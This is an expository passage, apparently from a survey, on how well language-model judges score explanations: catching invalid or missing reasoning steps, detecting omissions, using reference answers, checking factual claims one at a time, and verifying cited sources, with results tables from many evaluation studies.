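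The second experiment tested why explanations affect confidence. Some users got the explanation for the right week and others got one written for a different week. The mismatched explanation was as fluent as the real one and had plenty of content, but it described the wrong forecast. Average confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the mismatched one.

Lukassen and colleagues take this as evidence that an explanation raises confidence regardless of its content. The results suggest this but don't establish it. The rise was significant for real explanations (p = 0.002) and just short of significant for mismatched ones (p = 0.051), and the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.12). Both rises were small, about a tenth of a point. In the first experiment, the explanation did not significantly raise users' confidence once they had seen the SHAP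 values and the forecasting program's accuracy figures.

The fifth experiment has the clearest result, which is that explanations made users worse at spotting unreliable forecasts. The researchers corrupted the consumption history so that consumption looked low in cold weeks and high in warm ones, then regenerated the forecasts, SHAP values and written explanations from it. Users had to say whether each forecast was reliable. They caught 30% of the corrupted cases without an explanation and 15% with one. On genuine data, explanations slightly raised the share of forecasts that users correctly called reliable, from 95.0% to 98.3%. The explanations seem to have made users more willing to trust any forecast.

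People might react differently, and so might newer models, which could be better at noticing that a January week with hardly any heating is odd. But a judge scoring these explanations for fluency and coherence would have had no reason to mark them down, because they described the calculation in an orderly way even though its inputs were false.

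## Scoring whether the steps follow and whether any are missing

An explanation can read smoothly even if one of its steps doesn't follow, or if a step is missing. A judge has to do different things to notice these two faults. Consider a solution to a problem about a $40 shirt with 25% off and $5 for delivery:

> The discount is $10. The reduced price is $30. The total is $35.

If the second sentence gave the reduced price as $32, a judge could find the error by subtracting 10 from 40. If the second sentence were missing, the judge would have no statement to check, and would have to work out what a full solution contains, notice that this one lacks a step, and decide whether the gap matters. Most adults would fill the gap without thinking, but a teacher marking a ten-year-old's homework might want to see the step.

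The faults also overlap. If the solution said only "The total is $35", one reader might say the conclusion doesn't follow from anything, and another might say the working is missing.

### One set of solutions, two kinds of damage

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested judges on both invalid and missing steps, using the same mathematical solutions. Despite its title, the paper does not measure faithfulness, because no part of the test examines what led a model to its answer.

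Mittal and Arike started from PRM800K, a large collection of model-written solutions to competition-style problems in which people labelled every step. They kept 450 solutions with at least five steps, all labelled correct and useful, and the median length was 13 steps. To test step validity, they had a language model rewrite one step in each solution so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed, for example by swapping two quantities or reversing a comparison. To test completeness, they deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps between 30% and 90% of the way through each solution. The judges were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini, all from 2025.

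### Detecting a broken step

In the first test, each judge read the solution up to a certain step and decided whether that step followed, once with the broken step and once with the original.

| Judge | Broken steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 65.1 |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 81.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 71.3 |

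DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most broken steps, but it also flagged nearly three times as many sound ones as either of the other judges. It ranks last by the difference between the share of broken steps flagged and the share of sound steps flagged. This difference measures how well a judge tells the two apart, whereas the detection rate also rises when a judge flags more steps of both kinds. A judge that flagged steps at random would have a difference of zero, whether it flagged 10% of them or 90%.

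The difference gives misses and false alarms equal weight, which may not suit every use. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 12 more of every 100 broken steps than GPT-4.1 but wrongly flagged 18 more of every 100 sound ones. If broken and sound steps are equally common, DeepSeek-V3.1 is the better choice only when a miss is at least 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Compared with o4-mini, it caught fewer than 3 more broken steps per 100, which was not a statistically significant gain, and wrongly flagged 19 more sound ones per 100, so a miss would have to be about seven times as bad.

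False alarms matter more in real solutions because sound steps far outnumber broken ones. Suppose a judge checks every step of 100 solutions, each with 12 sound steps and one broken step. At the rates in the table, o4-mini would flag 92 broken steps and about 125 sound ones, while DeepSeek-V3.1 would flag 95 broken steps and about 355 sound ones. Roughly 42% of o4-mini's flags would point to a real error, compared with 21% of DeepSeek-V3.1's.

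Some of the false alarms may be due to the experiment's design. The prompts that Mittal and Arike print for the step-validity tests have a place for the steps but not for the problem. The first prompt also says that a step follows only if the context contains everything needed to derive it. Without the problem, a step such as "The discount is $10" would seem unsupported. If the judges didn't see the problem, they lacked information that a judge would normally have, and the false-alarm rates are too high.

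The judges also caught some kinds of error more often than others. The broken steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. It caught 93.1% of the steps in which only a number had changed, but 81.1% of the 37 steps that the rewriting had changed more substantially. A judge can check a symbol or number directly against an earlier line, but a reworded sentence may sound reasonable even when it is wrong. Many explanations that people want to score, such as refusal letters, are mostly prose, so their errors may be harder to catch.

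### Locating the error

In the second test, the judge read the whole solution and gave the number of the first step that didn't follow, or −1 if every step did.

| Judge | Named the exact step | Named any step | Flagged a flawless solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 68.0% | 94.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.6% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 88.4% | 49.3% |

All three judges reported an error in about nine out of ten faulty solutions, but they identified the faulty step much less often. They also reported an error in about half of the flawless solutions. A judge's report that a solution contains an error somewhere is therefore weak evidence that it does.

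A long solution gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm. If o4-mini wrongly flagged each sound step 10.4% of the time, independently of the others, it would flag at least one step in 1 − 0.896¹³, or about 76%, of flawless 13-step solutions. The actual figure is 40.4%, so o4-mini seems to be more lenient when it reads a whole solution, but false alarms still accumulate.

False alarms probably explain part of the gap between detecting an error and locating it. The judges had to report the first bad step, so a false alarm near the start would hide a real error further on. That would make their guesses too early, and on average they were 0.4 to 1.2 steps early. When the judges named a step, it was within two steps of the right one 76% to 81% of the time, which is close enough to help a person who is checking the solution anyway.

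A judge model may miss errors even when it has a correct solution to compare against. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, found that leading models of the time struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution with a reference solution in the prompt. Results improved when a model first wrote a corrected version that stayed close to the student's approach, which helped the judge use the information it already had.

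### Real errors and newer judges

The errors in *C2-Faith* were planted, whereas *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies errors that models make on their own. It contains 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in these solutions. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct items that the judge accepts and the share of incorrect items that it catches. A judge that guesses yes or no at random scores 50% on the first two tasks.

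| Judge | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 74.9% | 83.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% | 52.4% |

Converted to the same measure, the scores on the planted errors in *C2-Faith* are 85.7% for GPT-4.1 and 90.8% for o4-mini. GPT-4.1's drop is especially large. Its scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the incorrect ones, compared with 82.7% of the planted errors. Pandit and colleagues used harder problems and solutions from stronger solvers, so the mistakes were subtler. They also marked a step as incorrect if it lacked enough support or built on an earlier mistake, which is stricter than asking whether it follows from the previous steps.

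The stronger judges did much better, which suggests that the main limit is skill. But all four were still worse at locating the first error than at judging the whole solution, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In *LogicGraph*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found another way to raise accuracy. They compared models' verdicts on individual steps of logic puzzles with those of human experts. Given a reference answer, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with the experts on 77.3% of steps, its reasoning version on 87.2% and Gemini 3 Pro on 86.1%. They then had DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp translate each step into formal logic and used a theorem prover to check whether it followed. Agreement rose to 98.8%, even without a reference answer. This method suits puzzles that state every premise, but it would be harder to use on an explanation that relies on unstated background knowledge.

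When a judge scores full proofs, the wording of its prompt makes a large difference to its accuracy. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on expert-graded olympiad proofs. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt requiring strict step-by-step checking made the judges reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge checking one step at a time may miss how the proof's overall structure resolves an apparent problem.

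Newer models can also find errors in more specialised mathematics. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each reviewed two flawed proofs, one for each of two theorems about partial differential equations. Both models rejected both proofs, and they identified the same illegal choice of function in one of them. The test used only two proofs and neither was sound, so it can't show how often these judges would reject a sound proof.

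### Judges that fill the gaps themselves

Naik and colleagues describe a failure that involves both validity and completeness. When a proof did not cover all the necessary cases, GPT-OSS-120B made up the missing justification and therefore accepted the proof. A helpful reader also fills small gaps, but this gap was the reason the proof failed. Naik and colleagues found such repairs, along with cases in which the judge repeated the flawed reasoning, in all the models whose mistakes they examined.

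One of their remedies uses this habit by telling the judge to repair the proof first, then mark it incorrect if the repair was more than trivial. This replaces a vague question about whether the proof is acceptable with a more concrete one about how much had to be added. Together, 12 such specialised prompts caught nearly all of 140 known errors, but individual prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore built a second set of 12 calls and accepted a proof if the judge approved it in at least eight. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5% to 85.2%.

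A judge can also notice a fault without lowering its score much. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that judges sometimes identified a fatal error in a university-level proof and still gave it generous partial credit. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 praised the structure of a graph theory proof and gave it 0.9 out of 1.0, without mentioning that the proof never stated an assumption it needed.

### Scoring completeness

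For the completeness test in *C2-Faith*, the judges saw the problem and the shortened solution, and rated from 0 to 4 how much of the necessary reasoning was present. GPT-4.1 also produced the reference scores on the same scale, but its prompt included the original solution and the deleted steps.

| Middle steps deleted | Reference | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.75 | 3.90 |
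| 30% | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.63 | 3.86 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.26 | 3.67 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 2.91 | 3.29 |

With 70% of the middle steps removed, the judges still gave an average score of about 3 out of 4, while the reference average was 2.17. The judges' averages fell by only 0.61 to 0.87 points between the lightest and heaviest deletions, while the reference average fell by 1.30. The judges were also poor at telling which of the shortened solutions were more complete. The rank correlation between a judge's scores and the reference never exceeded 0.331, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

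This result calls for caution because no person checked the reference scores, and a model might score more harshly when its prompt lists what someone has removed. Mittal and Arike do have some evidence that GPT-4.1 didn't favour itself, since o4-mini's averages were closer to the reference at every level. They also used only one prompt per task, and they acknowledge that a better prompt might remove some of the failures.

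The scale is also coarse. A typical 13-step solution has eight middle steps and loses six of them at the 70% level, which leaves seven of the 13. The scale defines a 3 as "Most, but not all, relevant steps present," so a 3 isn't an absurd score for such a solution.

Some of the deleted steps may have been barely needed. Mittal and Arike chose them at random, so they could have removed arithmetic that any reader would restore or a result that a later line repeats. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that experts often omit steps they consider trivial, and that these gaps can still cause trouble for learners. The correlations may also be low partly because Mittal and Arike computed them separately at each deletion level, where solutions differ less in completeness than across the whole experiment.

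The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how generous the judges were by human standards. But it does show that GPT-4.1's scores depended heavily on whether it had the original to compare against. When it scored the same shortened solutions on the same scale with and without the original, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only between 0.13 and 0.33.

Smaller models were similarly lenient in a simpler test. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, deleted a required step from solutions to school-level word problems and asked four open models whether the answer followed. The models passed between 78.0% and 98.7% of the damaged solutions. The largest, Gemma-4-26B, flagged 4.7% of the solutions with a deleted step, 29.3% of those with an invented fact added, and 2.0% of intact ones. As Madiraju points out, passing a solution with a deleted step is defensible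 if a reader can infer the step from the rest, and the judges had not been told to require every step.

### Omissions that a judge could check

Mathematical gaps are ambiguous because a reader can often fill them. Researchers can avoid this by giving the judge the full text and a copy with something removed that it couldn't infer from the rest. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify what was missing from a document. The models performed poorly, and did worse when less was missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped substantially. This supports the paper's hypothesis that attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates parts of its input, works poorly for text that isn't there.

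*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* applied this kind of test to AI-written clinical notes. The judge, a GPT-family model, read the transcript of a consultation and a note that omitted one fact or contained one addition or alteration. The score is the probability that the judge rated the faulty note below an otherwise identical correct one, counting ties as half, so chance is 0.50. Across eight versions of its instructions, the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on additions and alterations but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A Gemini-family model showed the same pattern.

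The transcript contained everything needed to find these omissions, so the judge missed them because it lacked skill. Without the transcript, the judge would have lacked the necessary information, because a note that leaves out a patient's allergy can be identical to a correct note for a patient who has none.

In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review answer keys and found that the models detected planted additions six to seven times as often as planted omissions. They argue that a reviewer can question a wrong entry because it is written down, but has to think of a missing entry before questioning it, which is the same work as writing the key. A judge faces the same difficulty when it has to decide what an explanation should have included.

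### Checklists of required content

Giving a judge a list of facts helps it notice what is missing, but making it answer a separate question about each fact seems to help more. The study of clinical notes tested this on 131 notes that each lacked a fact. A judge that gave the whole note one score reached 0.570. Adding a list of the transcript's facts to the prompt raised this to 0.634, letting the judge reason at length without the list raised it to 0.670, and doing both raised it to 0.699. The best result, 0.786, came from a method that first extracted the facts from the transcript and then recorded for each one whether the note contained it.

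The benchmark was also built using lists of facts, which could have favoured this method. But a different fact-checking method with its own prompts did about as well, scoring 0.801.

Even then, the answers are hard to turn into a verdict. The notes contained about 38 facts, so one omission barely changed the average, which was 0.953 for complete notes and 0.929 for incomplete ones. A cutoff on the average caught 7.6% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.1% of the complete ones. Flagging a note whenever a critical fact was absent caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, but still only 24.6% on the full benchmark. Extending this rule to less important facts raised detection to 59.0%, but it then flagged 35.7% of complete notes, because good notes leave many such facts out.

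The contents of a checklist matter just as much. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) had three recent judges, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mark reports on the security of simulated computer systems. Each judge had a full inventory of the system. When they gave a verdict without a checklist, they passed every correct report, but they also passed 83.3%, 100% and 75.0%, respectively, of the reports that missed an important problem. Newer judges still had the weakness, at least when the prompt didn't tell them to check for completeness.

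Six checks that a researcher wrote for each system fixed this almost entirely. Using them, Sonnet caught every flawed report and passed 95.8% of the correct ones. This is a best case, because the researcher knew which faults had been planted. When Opus wrote 12 checks per system from the inventory alone, the three judges also caught every flawed report, but they passed between 0% and 4.2% of the correct ones. Opus's checks required things that weren't part of the task, such as a recommendation on how to fix a problem.

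The marking rule made this worse because a report had to pass every check, so a few unreasonable checks were enough to fail almost every report. Small errors also add up. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and these failures are independent, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of correct reports will pass. For another set of checks that Opus wrote, allowing one failure per report raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

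A model-written checklist can also be too short. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models a list of words and a simple rule, such as containing a double letter. The models were much better at deciding whether a given word satisfied the rule than at listing all the words that did. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering almost eliminated the gap. But reasoning didn't help GPT-5.1 write better tests for computer programs, where it had to work out the requirements from a description. Writing a checklist for an explanation is usually more like writing those tests.

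Judge models can be poor at finding omissions in medical answers when their standards differ from those of experts. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini look for dangerous omissions in answers to patients' questions. On 540 answers that clinicians had reviewed, the probability that a judge ranked a complete answer above an incomplete one was between 0.49 and 0.56, close to chance. Checklists written by the models did no better, at 0.50 to 0.51. More detailed instructions mostly made the judges call more answers incomplete, without making them much better at identifying the ones that were.

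When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully agreed only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge wanted a mention of pre-eclampsia and other conditions.

On a second dataset, the judges used criteria that clinicians had written, and their scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues rightly exclude these scores from their main results, because GPT-4.1 had used the same criteria to produce the reference labels. The scores suggest that the judges can apply an expert's criteria fairly consistently when given them, but they aren't evidence that the judges share clinicians' judgment.

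Experts can also improve a model's checklist by labelling examples, though another model may later remove the improvement. Asgari and colleagues showed Opus 36 reports labelled as passes or failures, and Opus revised its checklist. It stopped requiring recommendations and added a general question about whether the report covered every other real weakness in the inventory. The revised checklist caught every omission that its author hadn't anticipated. Asgari and colleagues then asked models to review the checklist for ambiguity and gaps, without the labels. The models deleted the general question for being vague, and the checklist then caught only 8% to 25% of the unanticipated omissions.

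## Scoring whether factual claims are true

A judge with no source to consult can check a factual claim against what it learned in training or work out the answer itself. It therefore tends to make errors where its own knowledge fails, and where it shares a mistake with the explainer, because it then scores the false claim as true.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about a business that leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. The business pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two, and must show the effect on its 2023 accounts. An accounting standard lets it spread the cost of a low-value lease evenly, so the $21,000 total comes to $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months of 2023. An explanation that ignores this rule might give the $3,000 paid that year. A judge model that applies the rule would catch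 the error, but one that doesn't could also arrive at $3,000 and mark the explanation correct.

### Judges that can't answer the question themselves

Krumdick and colleagues tested how often a judge model misjudges an answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark. Six language models each answered all 200 questions. Experts marked each answer three times and counted it as wrong if it contained any error. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the experts had no clear verdict, then had five of the six models judge the rest.

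Without a correct reference answer, the judges agreed closely with the experts only on questions the judges themselves had answered correctly. Having a judge write its own reference answer first did not solve this. When GPT-4o did so and then chose between a right and a wrong answer, its agreement with the experts (measured by Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on the questions it had got wrong. GPT-4o had answered only 68.1% of the finance questions correctly.

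*JudgeBench* showed that models are about as accurate at judging hard questions as at solving them. In the finance results, models also tend to misjudge answers to the same questions they fail to solve. A judge can therefore have decent average accuracy even though its verdicts are nearly useless on the questions where a user most needs help.

Adding judges helps less if they share the same gaps. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one judge had made on a medical benchmark. Three other judges gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. The study compared judges with each other, so it is only indirect evidence about whether explainers and judges share gaps, though both are language models with similar training.

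### The same answers with and without a reference

The most direct way to measure what a reference answer contributes is to have a judge mark the same texts with and without it. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,000 reasoning questions. Each question had one correct and one incorrect response, both checked by people, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time.

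| Judge | Accuracy with the reference | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.80% | 78.90% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.80% | 80.15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.00% | 74.40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.25% | 75.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.95% | 55.35% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.15% | 44.50% |

Of the 12 judges that Yan and colleagues tested this way, 11 were between 5.6 and 19 percentage points less accurate without the reference. Qwen3-32B's error rate, for example, rose from 4.2% to 21.1%. The exception was the smallest model, which did worse than guessing with or without the reference and evidently couldn't use it.

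The judge's size made much less difference than the reference. Without the reference, Qwen3-235B was only about six points more accurate than Qwen3-4B, which has roughly a sixtieth as many parameters. Qwen3-4B with the reference was nearly 12 points more accurate than Qwen3-235B without it. Krumdick and colleagues likewise found that a small Qwen model with an expert's answer could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

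The gap might be smaller on easier material, because Yan and colleagues kept only questions for which they had both right and wrong responses, which removed those that every model gets right. They also left out proofs and open-ended questions, so a judge with the reference only had to decide whether two short final answers matched, which is easier than checking all the claims in an explanation.

A reference helps only if it's correct. Krumdick and colleagues tried several kinds on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

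| Reference in the judge's prompt | Agreement with experts (κ) |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| An expert's answer, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

An irrelevant reference did about as well as none, so the judges benefited from the reference's content, not from a longer prompt. The checked GPT-4o answers did nearly as well as the experts' answers. The checking matters, because when the researchers reviewed the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, they found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

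The judges didn't always follow the wrong references, but they did so often enough to lose most of their agreement with the experts. A judge that always followed them would reject every correct answer, and its κ would be about zero. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in false reference answers to study this conflict and found that judges often graded by their own beliefs. That might protect users from a bad reference, but it's a problem when the reference is right and the judge's belief is wrong, which is when a reference is most needed.

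A single reference answer can also mislead a judge when many different answers would be acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had a judge check summaries of news articles. Showing it the article made its complaints more accurate, but adding a correct summary written by someone else removed 82% of that improvement. References helped on questions with a single answer. Explanations are often like summaries in that two good ones can use different facts.

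### Grades from legal examiners

Law is a hard test for a judge model, because a legal explanation can be well written and still rely on the wrong provision. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The written part requires a full judgment on an invented case. The official examiners marked the three judgments, and GPT-4o also marked them, using criteria taken from the official ones.

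| Writer | Total out of 100: examiners | Total out of 100: GPT-4o | Legal provisions out of 30: examiners | Legal provisions out of 30: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o gave all three judgments similar marks, well above the pass mark of 50, although the examiners thought Bielik's was far worse than the others. GPT-4o's marks were much closer to the examiners' for language, where it gave each judgment 8 out of 10 and they gave 7, 7 and 3.

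GPT-4o's prompt included a reference answer with the correct legal analysis and the numbers of the main articles, which should have been enough to detect when a judgment missed the central issue. But a reference answer can't list every possible error, and the examiners found judgments citing provisions that were irrelevant, misapplied or non-existent. GPT-4o could catch these errors only by recalling the statute accurately. It may not have been able to, since the newer GPT-4.1 correctly answered only 72% of the same exam's multiple-choice questions from memory.

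The study covers only three texts, and the examiners knew that AI had written them, which could have made their grading harsher. But they cited specific legal errors as their reasons, and they had found the judgments convincing at first glance. Karp and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o gave too much credit for style and length. More generally, persuasive wording can raise a judge model's score for a wrong solution.

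Having a judge grade texts whose proper grade is obvious can reveal this problem. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German law exams, has its judges grade the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gave high marks to the solution to a different case would be rewarding legal style.

Judge models do better on narrower legal questions. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts with those of human raters on GPT-4o's answers to statutory questions with official answers. The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge accepted about 3% of the answers that the raters called wrong and rejected 15% of those they called right, often because an answer was correct but not specific enough. The raters were two of the paper's authors, but they had the official answers and the relevant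 documents, so they mostly had to compare texts.

Examiners don't always agree with one another either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports that three examiners gave the same Thai bar exam answer 1, 7 and 8, while Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it between 5.5 and 6. The examiner who gave 1 did so because the answer omitted the decisive section of the law. The models identified the same omission but took off fewer marks for it, so they differed from that examiner on marking standards rather than on fact.

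### Checking one claim at a time

A single score is a poor way to report factual accuracy because it averages over the claims. Suppose a longer version of the bank's refusal letter made ten factual claims, nine of them true. If a judge's score from 1 to 5 rose in proportion to the share of true claims, this letter would get 1 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.6, which rounds to 5, the same score as a letter with no errors. Real scores may be even less informative, since *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that judges without a reference tend to give scores near the top of the scale, with many ties.

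The average is also the same whichever claim is false. Nine of the claims might be details such as the applicant's name and the date, while the tenth is the reason for the refusal.

The alternative is to split the explanation into single claims and check each one. This takes four steps:

1. List every statement that could be true or false. "Your debt is 48% of your income, above the 43% limit in the Harwick Report" contains at least three: the 48%, the existence of the report, and the limit it sets.
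2. Rewrite each claim so it makes sense on its own, by replacing words such as "it" and "this limit" with what they refer to.
3. Ask the judge about each claim separately, and let it answer "true", "false" or "can't tell".
4. Report the individual verdicts, or apply a rule such as failing the explanation if any important claim is false.

The "can't tell" option is useful because it separates claims the judge has checked from claims it could only guess at. A judge without a reference should choose it for the 48% figure, which is recorded only in the bank's files. A single score wouldn't show that the judge couldn't check the figure.

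Splitting an explanation into separate claims gives the judge no new information, so if it has learned something false, it will still produce a false verdict. False alarms also accumulate across claims, as they do across steps when a judge checks a solution step by step. Even so, a person who checks only the flagged claims can have far fewer to check.

The method works best when each claim can be compared with a text. Kumar and colleagues built a checker that links each claim to its evidence, using a small model that only tests whether one statement follows from another. On answers written from supplied documents, the checker found 92.7% of the errors that people had marked. A language-model judge with the same documents found about the same share (91.5%), but the checker raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries, which paraphrase their source more freely, the checker did little better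 than chance.

A careless split can also change what a claim means. If "high debt may lead to missed payments" is listed as "high debt leads to missed payments", the judge will check a stronger claim than the explainer made.

### Changes of style and changes of meaning

Changing "may lead to" to "leads to" can make a true claim false. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice such changes. They edited sentences to claim more than the evidence supported, and made other edits that changed only the style. They then asked seven judges in four subject areas to score how well each sentence kept within its evidence, and used a cutoff to turn the scores into verdicts.

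The study uses two measures:

- *S*, or invariance, is the share of style edits after which the judge's verdict stayed the same.
- *R*, or sensitivity, is the share of meaning edits after which the verdict changed.

An ideal judge would score 1 on both *S* and *R*. Neither score is informative alone, because a judge that gave every sentence the same verdict would have an *S* of 1 and an *R* of 0, while one that changed its verdict after every edit would have an *R* of 1 and an *S* of 0. The cutoff also affects both scores, so Chen and colleagues compared the judges at cutoffs where each judge had an *S* of at least 0.90.

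The judges were stable when only the style changed (average *S* of 0.945), but they kept the same verdict after about two-thirds of the changes in meaning (average *R* of 0.319). The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an *R* of 0.561, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, had an *R* of 0.093.

Some meaning edits made a claim cover more cases (scope edits), and the rest made it more definite about the same cases (strength edits).

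| Edit | Type | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("often" to "always") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Present a single observation as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 23.5% |
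| Remove a hedge ("may reduce" to "reduces") | Strength | 21.0% |
| Change only the style | Neither | 5.5% |

All seven judges were less sensitive to strength edits (0.262 on average) than to scope edits (0.383), though the difference was negligible for one judge. The two types overlap, since removing a condition was easier to detect than widening a population. But the judges mostly failed to detect when a cautious claim became a confident one. This is a serious weakness for scoring explanations, because a writer can make a supported claim unsupported by deleting one word.

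People could see these differences. Three annotators compared the sentences without knowing which was the original, and Chen and colleagues counted a meaning edit only if most of them agreed that it made the sentence claim too much. The annotators agreed about equally often on scope and strength.

The low sensitivity partly reflects how the study turned scores into verdicts. A judge could lower its score slightly for an overstated claim without crossing the cutoff, and this would count as a miss. The high invariance probably makes the judges look better than they are, because the study tested only changes to formatting, formality and word order. The researchers had also planned to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, but dropped those edits because the annotators couldn't agree that the meaning had stayed the same. The judges' prompt could have affected the results, but the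 paper doesn't include it. All seven judges were fairly light models, and stronger ones may well be more sensitive.

Tests of agreement with human raters can miss this weakness. In the same study, Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which of two MT-Bench answers people had preferred, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. The best program matched 67.4% of the human votes, so a judge could agree with people fairly often without checking whether either answer was true.

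### Stronger judges and search tools

Stronger judges have closed much of the gap on questions that a judge can answer by reasoning, most clearly on *JudgeBench*, where GPT-6 does much better than GPT-4o. The open models tested in *VerifyBench* are also well behind today's best, so removing the reference answer would probably reduce a current judge's accuracy less than it reduced theirs.

Using a stronger judge helps much less when the answer depends on a document the judge hasn't seen. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, on claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a source. Without the source, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%, where chance is 50%. Adding the source raised it by about 20 points, to between 77.5% and 79.5%, while the choice of judge changed it by about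 two points. This experiment tested consistency with a source, and a claim can be true even if a particular document doesn't support it. But the same difficulty arises whenever the only evidence for a claim is in a text the judge never learned or doesn't remember.

A search tool can supply that text, but the judge is then no longer reference-free. The judge may need only a small part of the text. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a judge given the most relevant 11% of a source found 98% as many errors as one given the full source. Hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by only 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document did more harm, raising the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

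These experiments supplied the documents, whereas a judge with a search tool has to find them and decide which to trust. The results suggest that a few irrelevant pages would do little harm, but relying on the wrong page could make the judge reject true claims. Search should help most with public facts that are recent or obscure. It can't help with the applicant's 48%, because the bank's files aren't on the web.

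## Scoring cited sources

A citation tells a judge where to check a claim, but that only helps if the judge can get to the source. There are three things to check, and real documents have failed on each of them:

- *Whether the source exists.* A 2022 security paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 conference. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, went through the complete conference proceedings and found no such paper.
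- *Whether the details are right.* Sixteen papers cite a real study called AugMix under the wrong title, possibly because a website's "cite" button supplies it.
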